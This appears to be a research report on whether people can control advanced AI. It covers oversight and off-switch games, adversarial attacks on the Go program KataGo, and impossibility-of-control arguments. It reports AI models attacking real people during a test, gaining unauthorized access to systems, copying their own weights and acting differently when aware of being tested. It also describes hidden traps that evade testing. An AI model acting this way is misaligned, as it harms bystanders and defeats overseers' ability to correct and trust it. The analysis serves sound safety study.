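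Garber and colleagues prove that if the person knows everything relevant that the machine knows, some optimal plan has the machine always wait. If the machine knows everything relevant that the person knows, some optimal plan has it never wait. One might hope to make a machine defer more by informing the person better, but this can backfire. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, running the code has these values:

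| Operating system | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the person sees only the first digit of the version number, the best plan is for the machine to always wait, which earns 1 on average. If they see the full number, the best plan is for the machine to run code A without asking and wait only with code B, which earns 4/3. When the machine waits, the person can then infer that the code is B and use the full version number to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on the other two.

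Better communication can also make a machine wait less often. A machine that can report everything it has seen loses nothing by always waiting. But when it can send only a few different messages, allowing one more can change the best plan from always waiting to almost never waiting.

In these examples, the machine bypasses the person because that serves the person better. This would be harmless if the payoffs captured everything people care about, but Garber and colleagues doubt they usually would.

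### Choosing when to oversee

People can't examine every decision a machine makes. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models a machine that chooses at each step whether to go ahead or ask, while a person chooses whether to trust it or oversee it. The person can intervene only if the machine asks and the person has chosen to oversee.

One theorem has two premises. The first is that whenever one player, the person or the machine, changes strategy, that player's payoff changes by the same amount as a single shared quantity. The second is that the person gets no separate benefit from the machine asking more often. Under these premises, if the machine gains by going ahead instead of asking at some step, the person doesn't lose. This is obvious when both players have the same payoff. When their payoffs differ slightly, the guarantee weakens quickly. If each player's reward is within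 0.1 of a shared reward at every step, and both players discount the future by 1 percent per step, the theorem guarantees only that the person loses no more than 40.

Another theorem covers games in which both players share a payoff that penalizes unsafe actions, asking and overseeing. If any safe plan exists, there is one that uses the least oversight, and neither player can reduce its penalties alone without making it unsafe. But the players may not find this plan. Suppose the penalty is 50 for an unsafe action and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. If the machine asks and the person oversees, the total penalty is only 0.2. If the machine goes ahead and the person trusts it, the penalty is 50. Neither can reduce it by changing alone, because preventing the unsafe action requires both asking and overseeing. This dangerous outcome is therefore also a Nash equilibrium.

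In Overman and Bayati's test on a small board with lava, the players learned to coordinate. Unsafe moves fell from about 15 percent to none, and the players settled on asking and overseeing about 28 percent of the time. Overman and Bayati also reduced safety violations in 144 scenarios in which an AI assistant uses tools such as email. A language model played the person in these scenarios, so the test doesn't show how human overseers would behave.

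Coordination can also fail because the person doesn't understand what a request means. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot that proposes to fetch an item from a high shelf. Fetching it is worth 430 to the operator if the shelf is sound and −840 if the shelf is broken. The robot's sensors show that the shelf is broken, but the operator thinks there is only a 30 percent chance that it is. She would approve the proposal because its expected value to her is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49.

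Asking lowers the payoff by 100, and the robot expects her to approve anyway, so it goes ahead and the stack topples. If she understood that the robot asks only when something is wrong, she would stop it. The robot doesn't know whether she minds such accidents, but asking would be worthwhile if the probability that she does were above 100/840, or about 12 percent. Over repeated rounds, she can learn from the accidents, or the robot can keep asking despite the lower payoff until she takes its requests as warnings. Tong's robot can only go ahead or ask. In the original game it could also have switched itself off, which would have prevented the accident.

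### Deferring and control

In the off-switch game the person decides only because the machine prefers to wait. The machine could disable the switch at any time, so the theorem doesn't establish control in this report's sense, which people have whatever the machine prefers. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define control by how the machine behaves and how this affects the person, without assuming anything about its motives. They call a machine shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

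- **Obedience:** it would shut down whenever the person asked, even in situations where they don't in fact ask.
- **Vigilance:** it ensures that the person asks whenever, given what they know, shutting down would be better than continuing.
- **Caution:** shutting it down would not leave the person worse off, on average, than some neutral level.

Vigilance rules out a machine that deceives people to avoid shutdown. Caution rules out one that makes itself indispensable, for example by taking over a power grid so that switching the machine off would black out a city.

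A machine is shutdown aligned if it shuts down whenever it should, whether or not anyone asks. Carey and Everitt show how this differs from user control with the example of a chatbot that manipulates a user into giving the wrong instruction and then does the opposite. The chatbot is shutdown aligned because it shuts down exactly when the user would really want it to, but the user has no control over it. If the user's values changed and they simply wanted the chatbot to obey, it would still disobey.

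Carey and Everitt use such changes of mind as a test of control. A machine is non-obstructive if a person whose values and behaviour change still does at least as well, on average, as if the machine had shut down. A machine is non-obstructive under every change that leaves the person as vigilant as before if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance. It doesn't have to be cautious, so a non-obstructive machine could still be indispensable.

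A shutdown-aligned machine ensures that the person is vigilant and obeys every shutdown request it actually receives, provided that it is cautious, can reliably shut down, doesn't always shut down, and is suitably uncertain about the person's values. To be suitably uncertain, its beliefs must allow that stopping might be right whenever the person asks it to stop or isn't vigilant. Carey's machine with the sign error fails this condition.

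Carey and Everitt also propose building the three conditions into a machine as constraints on whatever goal it pursues. Vigilance and caution are hard to specify because both depend on what is good for the person. If designers could specify that, they could have the machine pursue it directly. Obedience doesn't depend on the person's values, but it requires a definition of shutdown that also covers any agents the machine has given its work to.

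## Do the premises about access, prediction and rationality hold in 2026?

Ismail states his premises for every finite game in which two players take turns and see all earlier moves. Nobody could meet Access and Rationality in all of those games, but his proof uses only the centipede game. If the machine doesn't randomize, knowing its strategy and best-responding in that one game would be enough.

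### Access

Ismail uses "access" to mean knowing what the machine would do at every point in a game. In practice, people may have a model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine its behaviour), some understanding of how it chooses, or only records of how it behaved in tests.

Anyone with the weights can run a private copy of the machine, which in a small game is nearly enough to predict its play. A strategy for the six-move centipede game consists of six probabilities of stopping, one for each of the three moves in each role. Someone who put a copy in each of these positions 1,000 times would usually know each probability to within about three percentage points. But language models normally choose each word at random, so the person would still not know which move the machine will make in a particular game. In this situation, a machine that randomizes can finish ahead of a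 person who plays the best response.

In a large game, having a program's weights is very different from knowing its strategy. The board game Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, far too many to check one by one. KataGo, the strongest public Go program, appeared in 2019, and many players and professionals have practised against it and used it to analyse games. Yet Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, knew of nobody who had exploited the weaknesses they found in it.

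Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal states. In Anthropic's 2026 audit of its model Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored how closely the internal states were connected to the model's actions. The readouts connected an awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43 percent of the transcripts, compared with 36 percent for the earlier Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. The readouts are evidence that the awareness influenced a choice, but a person who wants to best-respond needs to know what the model would have chosen without it.

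Watching a model in tests has the same weakness. Even the six probabilities for the centipede game would be unreliable if the model played differently when it suspected a test. The UK government's AI Security Institute also reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that tests of models before their release indicate that several of the features that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

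Asking a model whether an attack would harm real people does not reliably predict whether it will attack. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in other companies' models.

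Even complete records of a model's actions take a lot of work to read. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts, finding three of these incidents but missing the fourth. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, of which an initial scan flagged 9.2 million for a Claude model to review. This second search found no other cases as serious. Both searches covered only what had already happened, but a strategy also includes what a model would do in situations that have never come up.

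### Beating a superhuman Go program

Partial access can still be very useful. Wang and colleagues trained adversary programs solely to beat KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human professional. The adversaries could run KataGo's neural network on any position but could not see its weights. While KataGo had learned by playing against itself, the adversaries learned by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo, and they used its network to predict its replies when they looked ahead.

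The first adversary won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo's network when the network played without searching ahead. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. When Wang and colleagues barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

A second adversary, trained against the repaired program, lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. The adversary won 97 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, after training with about 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary generally plays Go poorly, and human amateurs beat it.

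One member of the team, an expert Go player, learned the trick from the adversary's game records and won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. The expert won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have since used the trick against several other leading programs. So one group's access to one program helped people without that access beat other programs. Wang and colleagues warn that an attacker could likewise develop an attack on an open program and use it against a closed one.

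In December 2022, KataGo's developers tried to defend it against the ring attack by starting 0.08 percent of its training games from positions in which the attack was under way. The existing adversary soon lost almost every game, but it recovered with more training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others, and newly trained adversaries defeated all three. The table lists some of the results from both teams. KataGo plays better when it examines more positions before each move.

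| Version of KataGo | Attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2022 | Ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| Original, 2022 | Ring | 10 million | 72% |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2023 | Retrained ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | New ring | 512 | 81% |
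| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, expecting to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. KataGo had trained under this rule, and one of its inputs marks the moves that the rule forbids.

In the nine-round defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo beat the earlier adversaries but lost to new ones, one of which took less than 5 percent as much computing power to train. The third defence was a Go program that used a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer, but it also lost to ring attacks. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, since a program that only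 plays opponents like itself may never need to judge such positions correctly.

### Unpredictability

AI can now predict people's choices in experiments better than earlier psychological models could. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a version of the language model Llama 3.1 70B trained further on more than 10 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments. Centaur's average error was 0.44 on people whose data it had not seen, compared with 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the choice a person actually made, so these averages correspond to typical probabilities of about 64 and 57 percent.

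These figures measure how well a model predicts one choice at a time, given the person's earlier choices. Predicting a strategy is harder, because a strategy includes what the person would do in situations that never arise. A closer test is to have the model generate a whole series of choices by itself. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur did about as well as people on average in a task that involved exploring two options. But *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports that in this kind of task Centaur failed to reproduce how people's choices improve over time and depend on how many choices remain. In another task, the original Llama model predicted choices less accurately than Centaur but generated more realistic behaviour.

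Knowing how a person has behaved elsewhere helps only a little in predicting their choices. In *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) had about 600 people each complete two of four kinds of task: learning from rewards, weighing risks and delays, judging patterns, and social games such as the ultimatum game. They trained a smaller model to predict a person's choices in one task from that person's choices in another. The model could also see the choices the person had already made in the task it was predicting.

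| Kind of task predicted | Score without the other task | Score with someone else's choices from it | Score with the person's own choices from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from rewards | 0.810 | 0.798 | 0.774 |
| Weighing risks and delays | 0.889 | 0.858 | 0.790 |
| Judging patterns | 0.804 | 0.786 | 0.780 |
| Social games | 1.125 | 1.119 | 1.065 |

The typical probability given to a person's actual answer rose from about 32 to about 34 percent for social games, and from about 41 to about 45 percent for choices involving risks and delays. In one of the learning tasks, the model's predictions varied less from person to person than people's real results did.

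Researchers can also simulate individuals from what they say about themselves, as Joon Sung Park and colleagues did with interviews. Asano and colleagues caution that such accounts can be incomplete and that the simulations can be sensitive to the prompt's wording.

None of these experiments gave people a reason to be unpredictable. Suppose a machine plays matching pennies and guesses the person's side correctly 64 percent of the time. It wins an average of 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28 pennies per round. If the person starts tossing a fair coin, the machine's average winnings fall to zero, however much information it has about the person. High accuracy with ordinary participants therefore doesn't show that a machine could predict someone who is trying to be unpredictable.

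Accuracy figures are even less relevant to the premise as Ismail defines it, because a person could be free to defy a model's next prediction even if the model had correctly predicted all their previous choices.

Randomizing to avoid being predictable can also leave a person worse off. In the centipede game, someone who knows the machine's plan usually has just one best response, and any other choice lowers their payoff.

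### Rationality

People can compute a best response if the game is small and they know the machine's strategy. In the six-move centipede game, a person in either role has only four plans to compare, stopping at one of their three moves or never stopping. Given the machine's probabilities, the arithmetic takes a few minutes.

Nobody can compute an exact best response in Go. If a person could, Ismail's conclusion would not need the centipede game. Suppose a program plays Go imperfectly in at least one of the two roles. A person who best-responds gets a better result in that role than they would if both sides played perfectly, and at least as good a result in the other. They therefore outperform the program over a contest, even if it randomizes. A machine with the finite computing power Ismail assumes could avoid this only by playing perfectly in every zero-sum game, including games far larger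 than Go. Taken literally, the Rationality premise therefore rules out any machine short of that standard, but only by assuming the person can do calculations that no existing machine can do.

People can find a good response with a machine's help. Wang and colleagues used the equivalent of 2,223 days of computing on one of their graphics processors to find the ring attack, which an expert could then learn from game records. Players without that help had used KataGo for years and not found it.

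This kind of help depends on favourable conditions. KataGo's network stayed fixed while the adversary trained against it, and the adversary could lose any number of practice games. When the developers changed KataGo, the attack stopped working until the adversary had trained for the equivalent of another 1,155 days. Tseng and colleagues found that when KataGo examined four times as many positions per move, a successful attack took slightly more than four times as much computing. Wang and colleagues think it plausible that much more defensive training could make exploiting KataGo impractical. Such help would also be harder to get against a machine that people could not copy, or in a conflict where the first mistake did serious damage.

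### Superhuman Machine

When Ismail's journal article appeared in March 2024, King's College London stated that AI had achieved superhuman performance only in zero-sum games such as chess and backgammon. In King's College London's *New research could reshape our understanding of AI* (2025), Ismail said that people are naturally good at finding mutually beneficial outcomes and that current AI struggles to do so. Neither statement cites an experiment. The second also groups document translation and coding with chess as "zero-sum" tasks. Success at translation and coding is easy to define, but they aren't zero-sum, because someone who asks an AI system to translate a letter doesn't lose when it succeeds.

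AI had already done well in Diplomacy, a game that depends on cooperation, in which seven players negotiate alliances and then all move at the same time. In 2022 Meta's program Cicero played 40 online games against people, scored more than twice the human average, and ranked in the top 10 percent of participants who had played more than once. This result is strong but not superhuman. Ismail's theorem also does not cover Diplomacy, because it concerns two players who move in turn.

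Good results in repeated dilemmas or bargaining would not settle the matter either. A model could earn more than people usually do in such games and still fail Ismail's definition, which requires that the person never earn more than the machine in any game. A proper test would have people play both roles against the model in games such as the centipede game, with and without knowledge of its strategy, and would record both players' payoffs. Researchers could then compare the model's payoff with the human average, and with its opponent's payoff to see which player earned more.

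The definition conflicts with Ismail's own idea of success in general-sum games. His solution concept, optimin, is meant to give players or AI systems good results that are guaranteed even if others act opportunistically. In the six-move centipede game, a first player who never stops still gets 5 if the second player takes advantage by stopping at the last move, compared with 2 for stopping at once. Yet under Ismail's theorem, the machine that never stops is outperformed because it loses the contest 16–12.

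KataGo fails the definition even in a zero-sum game. It can beat any human professional who plays normally, but it loses most of its games to an expert who knows the ring attack. It is also not general, because it plays only Go. The Go results are evidence that a machine can be far better than people on average and still have weaknesses a person can exploit.

### Guarding data and granting access

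Based on the theorem, Ismail recommends that policymakers control access to certain data about people, so that machines can't predict people's behavior. Ismail also recommends that they give selected policymakers and AI researchers access to research on superhuman machines, so that people can know the machines' strategies.

The theorem doesn't support the first recommendation, since Unpredictability is redundant, and the experiments give it limited support at best. Centaur learned from tens of thousands of people and can predict the behaviour of people it has never encountered. Withholding one person's records would therefore do little to protect that person, at least in tasks like these, where their choices in another task improved predictions only slightly. To make people in general harder to predict, governments would have to restrict data from psychological experiments on a large scale.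 Researchers share such data to help others study human behaviour. Asano and colleagues, for example, published the choices of 591 participants and left out the 10 who did not want theirs released. Privacy is a good reason for consent rules like this one, but they don't keep a machine from learning how people tend to behave.

The second recommendation resembles what some governments and companies already do. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the government's science department, says it has "priority access to top models", and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers two years of research on more than 30 leading systems. Anthropic has prepared transcripts for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems. While assembling them, Anthropic found the transcripts that its first search had missed, so the work was useful even before METR examined the material.

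These arrangements provide much less than Access in Ismail's sense. Evaluators can run a model in many situations and read what it did, but they can't list what it would do in every situation, and a model may behave differently if it detects signs that it is being tested. Access can also be interrupted, as when AISI paused its highest-risk cybersecurity tests after the July 2026 incident. AISI resumed most of its evaluation work around the start of October, with real-time monitoring of the tests and tighter limits on internet access, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

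In the theorem, the person with access also plays against the machine. An institute tests models on behalf of millions of people who will see the results only if someone publishes them. The Go expert could use the ring attack because the adversary's game records were available, and KataGo's developers used the same discovery to improve their program. Giving access to a few researchers would have similar benefits only if they could share their findings with the people who use the machine and those who can repair it. Publishing a weakness also helps anyone who wants to exploit it, so evaluators may sometimes need to tell the developer first.

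## Has anyone proved that advanced AI cannot be controlled?

No one has proved that advanced AI cannot be controlled. Researchers have proved that no procedure can correctly judge every possible program and that, under widely believed assumptions, checking some finite systems takes impractically long. Neither result means that people cannot stop, correct or redirect an AI system. People who argue that control is impossible need further premises, which they either assume or build into their definitions.

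### Yampolskiy's case

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, argues that the problem of controlling advanced AI has no solution, and that people can hope for safer AI but never completely safe AI. The main argument is that control requires solving several unsolvable problems, such as predicting, explaining and verifying what a system will do. This argument works only if control requires solving those problems completely, and switching a system off does not require that.

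Yampolskiy also argues from the meaning of control. He describes the problem as how humanity can "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence". Suppose a passenger tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it takes the passenger to the gym without waiting for orders, because exercise would do them good.

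Yampolskiy concludes that no arrangement offers both control and safety, because people who stay in charge can give dangerous orders and people who hand over the decisions are no longer in charge. This argument depends on requiring control to be safe. A passenger who orders a car to stop on the highway is controlling it if it obeys, even though stopping there is dangerous.

Yampolskiy considers the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He accepts that people can fully control and verify a simple tic-tac-toe program, and leaves the cases in between to later work. He holds that partial safety doesn't exist when humanity's survival is at stake. But a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe is far better than a one-in-ten chance.

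### Five kinds of impossibility

In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy sorted the known results by what puts the goal out of reach.

| Kind | What puts the goal out of reach | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Finite rules can't settle infinitely many cases | No program can tell whether every program will stop |
| Indistinguishability | Different causes produce the same data | Nobody can recover a system's hidden state if two states always give the same output |
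| Induction | Limited experience fits many hypotheses | Averaged over all possible problems, every learning method does equally well |
| Trade-offs | Goals compete with one another | Arrow's theorem |
| Intractability | A solution exists but takes too much time or memory | Building ethical behaviour into machines from the bottom up |

Brcic and Yampolskiy also recorded which claims had proofs. They listed the impossibility of verifying AI and of containing it as proved, and the impossibility of explaining it and of interrupting it as unproved. The claim about interruption is the closest to whether people can stop a system. They cited Yampolskiy's paper for uncontrollability itself, but marked the proof as not rigorous and as holding only "under degenerate conditions". A proof that no machine can obey every order may establish little, because it could rest on a paradoxical order such as "disobey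 this order", which nobody needs a machine to obey.

Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that deductive results rule out 100 percent guarantees of security, which is a much weaker claim than ruling out control. Similarly, the good regulator theorem implies that the simplest of the optimal controllers must mirror the system it controls, but they point out that a sufficiently good controller need not be optimal.

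### The halting problem

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop on that input. If such a program existed, someone could write a second program that uses the first to predict whether the second will stop and then does the opposite, which would make the prediction wrong.

In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues applied this result to containing a superintelligence. Containment in their model requires a checker that determines in advance whether running a program would harm people, so that it can block the harmful ones. A superintelligence could run any program, so the checker has to handle all of them. The proof that no such checker exists is short:

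1. Take any program T and any input for it.
2. Write a new program that first runs T on that input, with no effect on the outside world, and does something harmful if T stops.
3. Give the new program to the checker. It is harmful exactly when T stops, so a correct checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

The proof is sound, and it holds however fast the checker runs. It shows that no checker can handle every program, always give an answer, and never be wrong. Dropping any one of these three demands makes it possible to meet the other two.

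Each way out has a useful version. Builders can restrict themselves to programs that are easy to judge, such as those that limit how many times each loop can repeat, or supply a proof of harmlessness with each program. The checker then only has to check the proof, which is usually much easier than finding one. Alternatively, the checker can give no answer for some programs, and operators can refuse to run them.

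The checker can also err safely, by rejecting a harmless program. Suppose T searches for a counterexample to an unproved conjecture about numbers. The new program is then harmful only if the conjecture is false. A cautious checker can reject it anyway, because it contains a harmful routine. If the conjecture is true, the rejection is a mistake, but it blocks only a useless program. People can also stop a running program without knowing whether it would ever have stopped by itself.

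Today's language models are hard to check for harm mainly because there are too many possible inputs and no complete definition of harm to check the replies against. With 100,000 possible word fragments, there are 10¹⁰⁰ different prompts of just 20 fragments. The halting problem is not the main obstacle, because producing each word takes a limited number of steps and developers can cap the length of a reply, so the model always stops.

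### Claims from 2025 and 2026

Yao (2025) argues in *The Alignment Trap* that checking whether even one finite system is perfectly safe is too hard. In the argument, a system's input sets each of the *m* variables in a logical formula to true or false. The system acts safely if the input makes the formula true and unsafely if it makes the formula false, so it is perfectly safe only if every input makes the formula true. Deciding whether this holds is "coNP-complete". A counterexample, once found, can be checked quickly, but no known method is always fast at showing that there are none. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

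The reduction is correct, but it being a barrier to safety depends on Yao's explicit assumption that a system counts as safe only if someone has proved that it won't cause a catastrophe on any possible input. The proof also covers small error rates, but only those below 2^(−*m*), the fraction of all inputs that a single input represents.

Yao nevertheless applies the result to a tolerance of one error in a billion for any sufficiently complex system. This is backwards, because the tolerance the proof covers shrinks as the number of variables *m* grows. Once *m* is 30 or more, one in a billion is larger than 2^(−*m*), so the proof doesn't cover it. The proof does cover it with 29 variables, but then there are only about 537 million inputs, and a computer can try them all.

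Yao also claims to prove that the safe settings of a neural network take up zero volume among all possible settings, but the proof is wrong. A network that refuses every request by a wide margin will still refuse them after any small enough change to its settings, so such settings take up some volume. In Yao's own test of 50,000 random policies, 186 (0.372 percent) met the safety threshold. A further theorem, that training almost never reaches the safe settings, relies on the axiom that they form an extremely thin set.

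*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) presents a trilemma in which no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable at once. A verifier is sound if it never approves an unsafe system, complete if it approves every safe one, and tractable if it is fast enough to use.

The trilemma depends mainly on the premise that the verifier must cover every possible case. If it must guarantee safety across all possible finite machines, soundness and completeness contradict each other even without the tractability requirement. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that an exhaustive search can settle whether one fixed finite system is safe. In that case, the trilemma depends on P ≠ PSPACE, the unproved assumption that some problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory need more than a moderate amount of time. In both cases, completeness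 is the natural property to give up, since a verifier can reject systems that it can't prove safe.

Gumbau Mezquita also considers systems that rewrite themselves, and proves that under certain conditions no algorithm can tell in every case whether the next version will preserve a safety property. The paper concludes that only systems that have stopped changing in what they compute can have certified, lasting safety, but that doesn't follow. Suppose a fixed outer program removes forbidden commands from an inner program's output, and gives a default reply if the inner program takes too long. The inner program can rewrite itself forever, but as long as it can't alter the outer program, no version of it can get a forbidden command through.

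Gumbau Mezquita treats such shields as sacrificing something, such as the system's generality. The conclusion then follows from defining a general system as one that can modify itself without restriction. Gumbau Mezquita also acknowledges that self-modifying systems may be safe.

The argument in Sekatskaya (2026), *Against Coercion*, depends even more on a definition. Under that definition, people can control an AI permanently only if they can anticipate and pre-empt every countermeasure it might take. A superintelligence is by definition faster and more intelligent than they are, so Sekatskaya says their eventual failure "logically follows from the definition of control".

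Even with this definition, the conclusion follows only if greater intelligence always produces a countermeasure that works. A beginner who has learned the method can checkmate a lone king with a king and queen, however brilliant the opponent, because the position allows no defence. Whether people could keep a superintelligence in such a position is an empirical question.

Sekatskaya does offer evidence that controlling advanced AI would be hard. In one experimental setting, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus tried to copy its own weights elsewhere in 35 to 80 percent of cases. This is a good reason to worry about control, but it is not part of a proof that control is impossible.

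### From a theorem to the world

An impossibility theorem about the general case may not apply to a particular case. Arbital's *No-Free-Lunch theorems are often irrelevant* gives the example of protein folding. Finding the lowest-energy shape of an arbitrary protein is, roughly speaking, an intractable problem, but living things use proteins that fold reliably. Developers could likewise choose AI systems that are easy to check, though it is a separate question whether such systems can also do what people want. The article also gives the second law of thermodynamics as an example of a sweeping theorem that does apply in practice.

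Controlling one system is also different from controlling all of them. Yampolskiy quotes a proof that the "global" control problem has no solution, because someone could take a program with proven safeguards, remove the safeguards and release copies. This is a good reason to guard such programs against theft, but it doesn't show that the original program was uncontrollable.

A proof that certainty is impossible does not rule out high probability. If a system passes *n* random tests, its failure rate is probably below 3/*n*, since a system with a higher rate would have less than a 5 percent chance of passing them all. Passing three thousand tests can therefore support a limit of one failure in a thousand, and passing three billion can support one in a billion. This evidence applies only if the system later meets situations like those in the tests. Even a low failure rate can also produce frequent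 failures when a system makes many decisions. Yao calculates that a system that makes 1,000 decisions a second and fails once in a billion decisions will fail about every 11.6 days.

Engineers often accept a bad worst case because it seldom occurs. Yao argues that a highly capable AI with the wrong goals would search for the rare inputs on which safeguards fail, and so turn every deployment into a worst case. This is a serious objection to relying on random tests. The adversaries that beat KataGo at Go found weaknesses of this kind.

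But an adversary of this kind looks for weaknesses in the system people actually built, while the halting argument's worst case is drawn from all possible programs, including many that nobody would choose to run. And if finding a dangerous input is intractable, the AI faces the same difficulty in finding one.

The exception is a weakness that the AI itself has planted. Yao describes a trap that depends on a secret key and goes off on about half of all inputs, so 20 random tests would miss it less than one time in a million. A trap that responds only to one long password could escape any practical number of tests.

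Finally, a theorem may use ordinary words in a technical sense. A later paper by Yao, *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (2025), argues that every useful neural network has catastrophic failures. In that paper, a failure is "catastrophic" if a small change in input causes a large change in output, whether or not anyone is harmed. An age check would meet that definition if it turned someone away the day before their eighteenth birthday and admitted them the next day.

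Both arguments also set a demanding standard for control. Alfonseca and colleagues require a perfect judgment in advance, and Sekatskaya requires people to pre-empt every countermeasure. Someone ready to switch the AI off may need neither. An AI whose actions people can't predict might disable the switch before they notice, but that depends on the particular system and its safeguards, and people would need evidence about both.

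### When a trusted premise falls

Most arguments from intractability also rest on conjectures, which weakens them. In October 2026 AI systems refuted a well-known one, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions that each involve three variables. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that every method for solving it takes at least 2^(*cn*) steps for *n* variables, where *c* is a fixed positive number.

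OpenAI published a method whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of *n*. One of Anthropic's internal models discovered another, published in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Both companies produced computer-checked proofs.

Many hardness results had assumed the hypothesis, including the result that finding the largest group of mutually connected points in a network of *n* points takes exponential time. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow stresses in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that such results may still be true, although the hypothesis no longer supports them. The new method also does not improve on existing methods for some other hard problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities.

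In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), on the same blog, Fortnow admitted that nobody could be completely confident in assumptions like the hypothesis's stronger form, but thought that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them soon. People believed such conjectures partly because years of attempts to find faster methods had failed. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), also on Computational Complexity, reproduces a draft from about two years earlier that gives this reason for believing several related conjectures, and comments that it is "not mathematical evidence".

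None of the central proofs about AI discussed here uses the hypothesis. The halting argument and the game-theoretic theorems, such as Ismail's, need no assumption about speed. Yao's reduction and Gumbau Mezquita's trilemma don't use the hypothesis either, but both papers claim more than their proofs support.

Yao says that verifying a powerful AI could take longer than the age of the universe. That wouldn't follow even if no method always ran in polynomial time, meaning time that grows only as a fixed power of the input's size. Gumbau Mezquita claims that P ≠ PSPACE rules out every method faster than exponential, but it rules out only polynomial-time methods, and many running times lie between polynomial and exponential. Before October 2026, the Exponential Time Hypothesis could have supported such claims. They may still be true, but they now need a different argument.

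The refutation would not speed up a safety check on any real system. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that OpenAI's method amounts to an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could store an input with that many.
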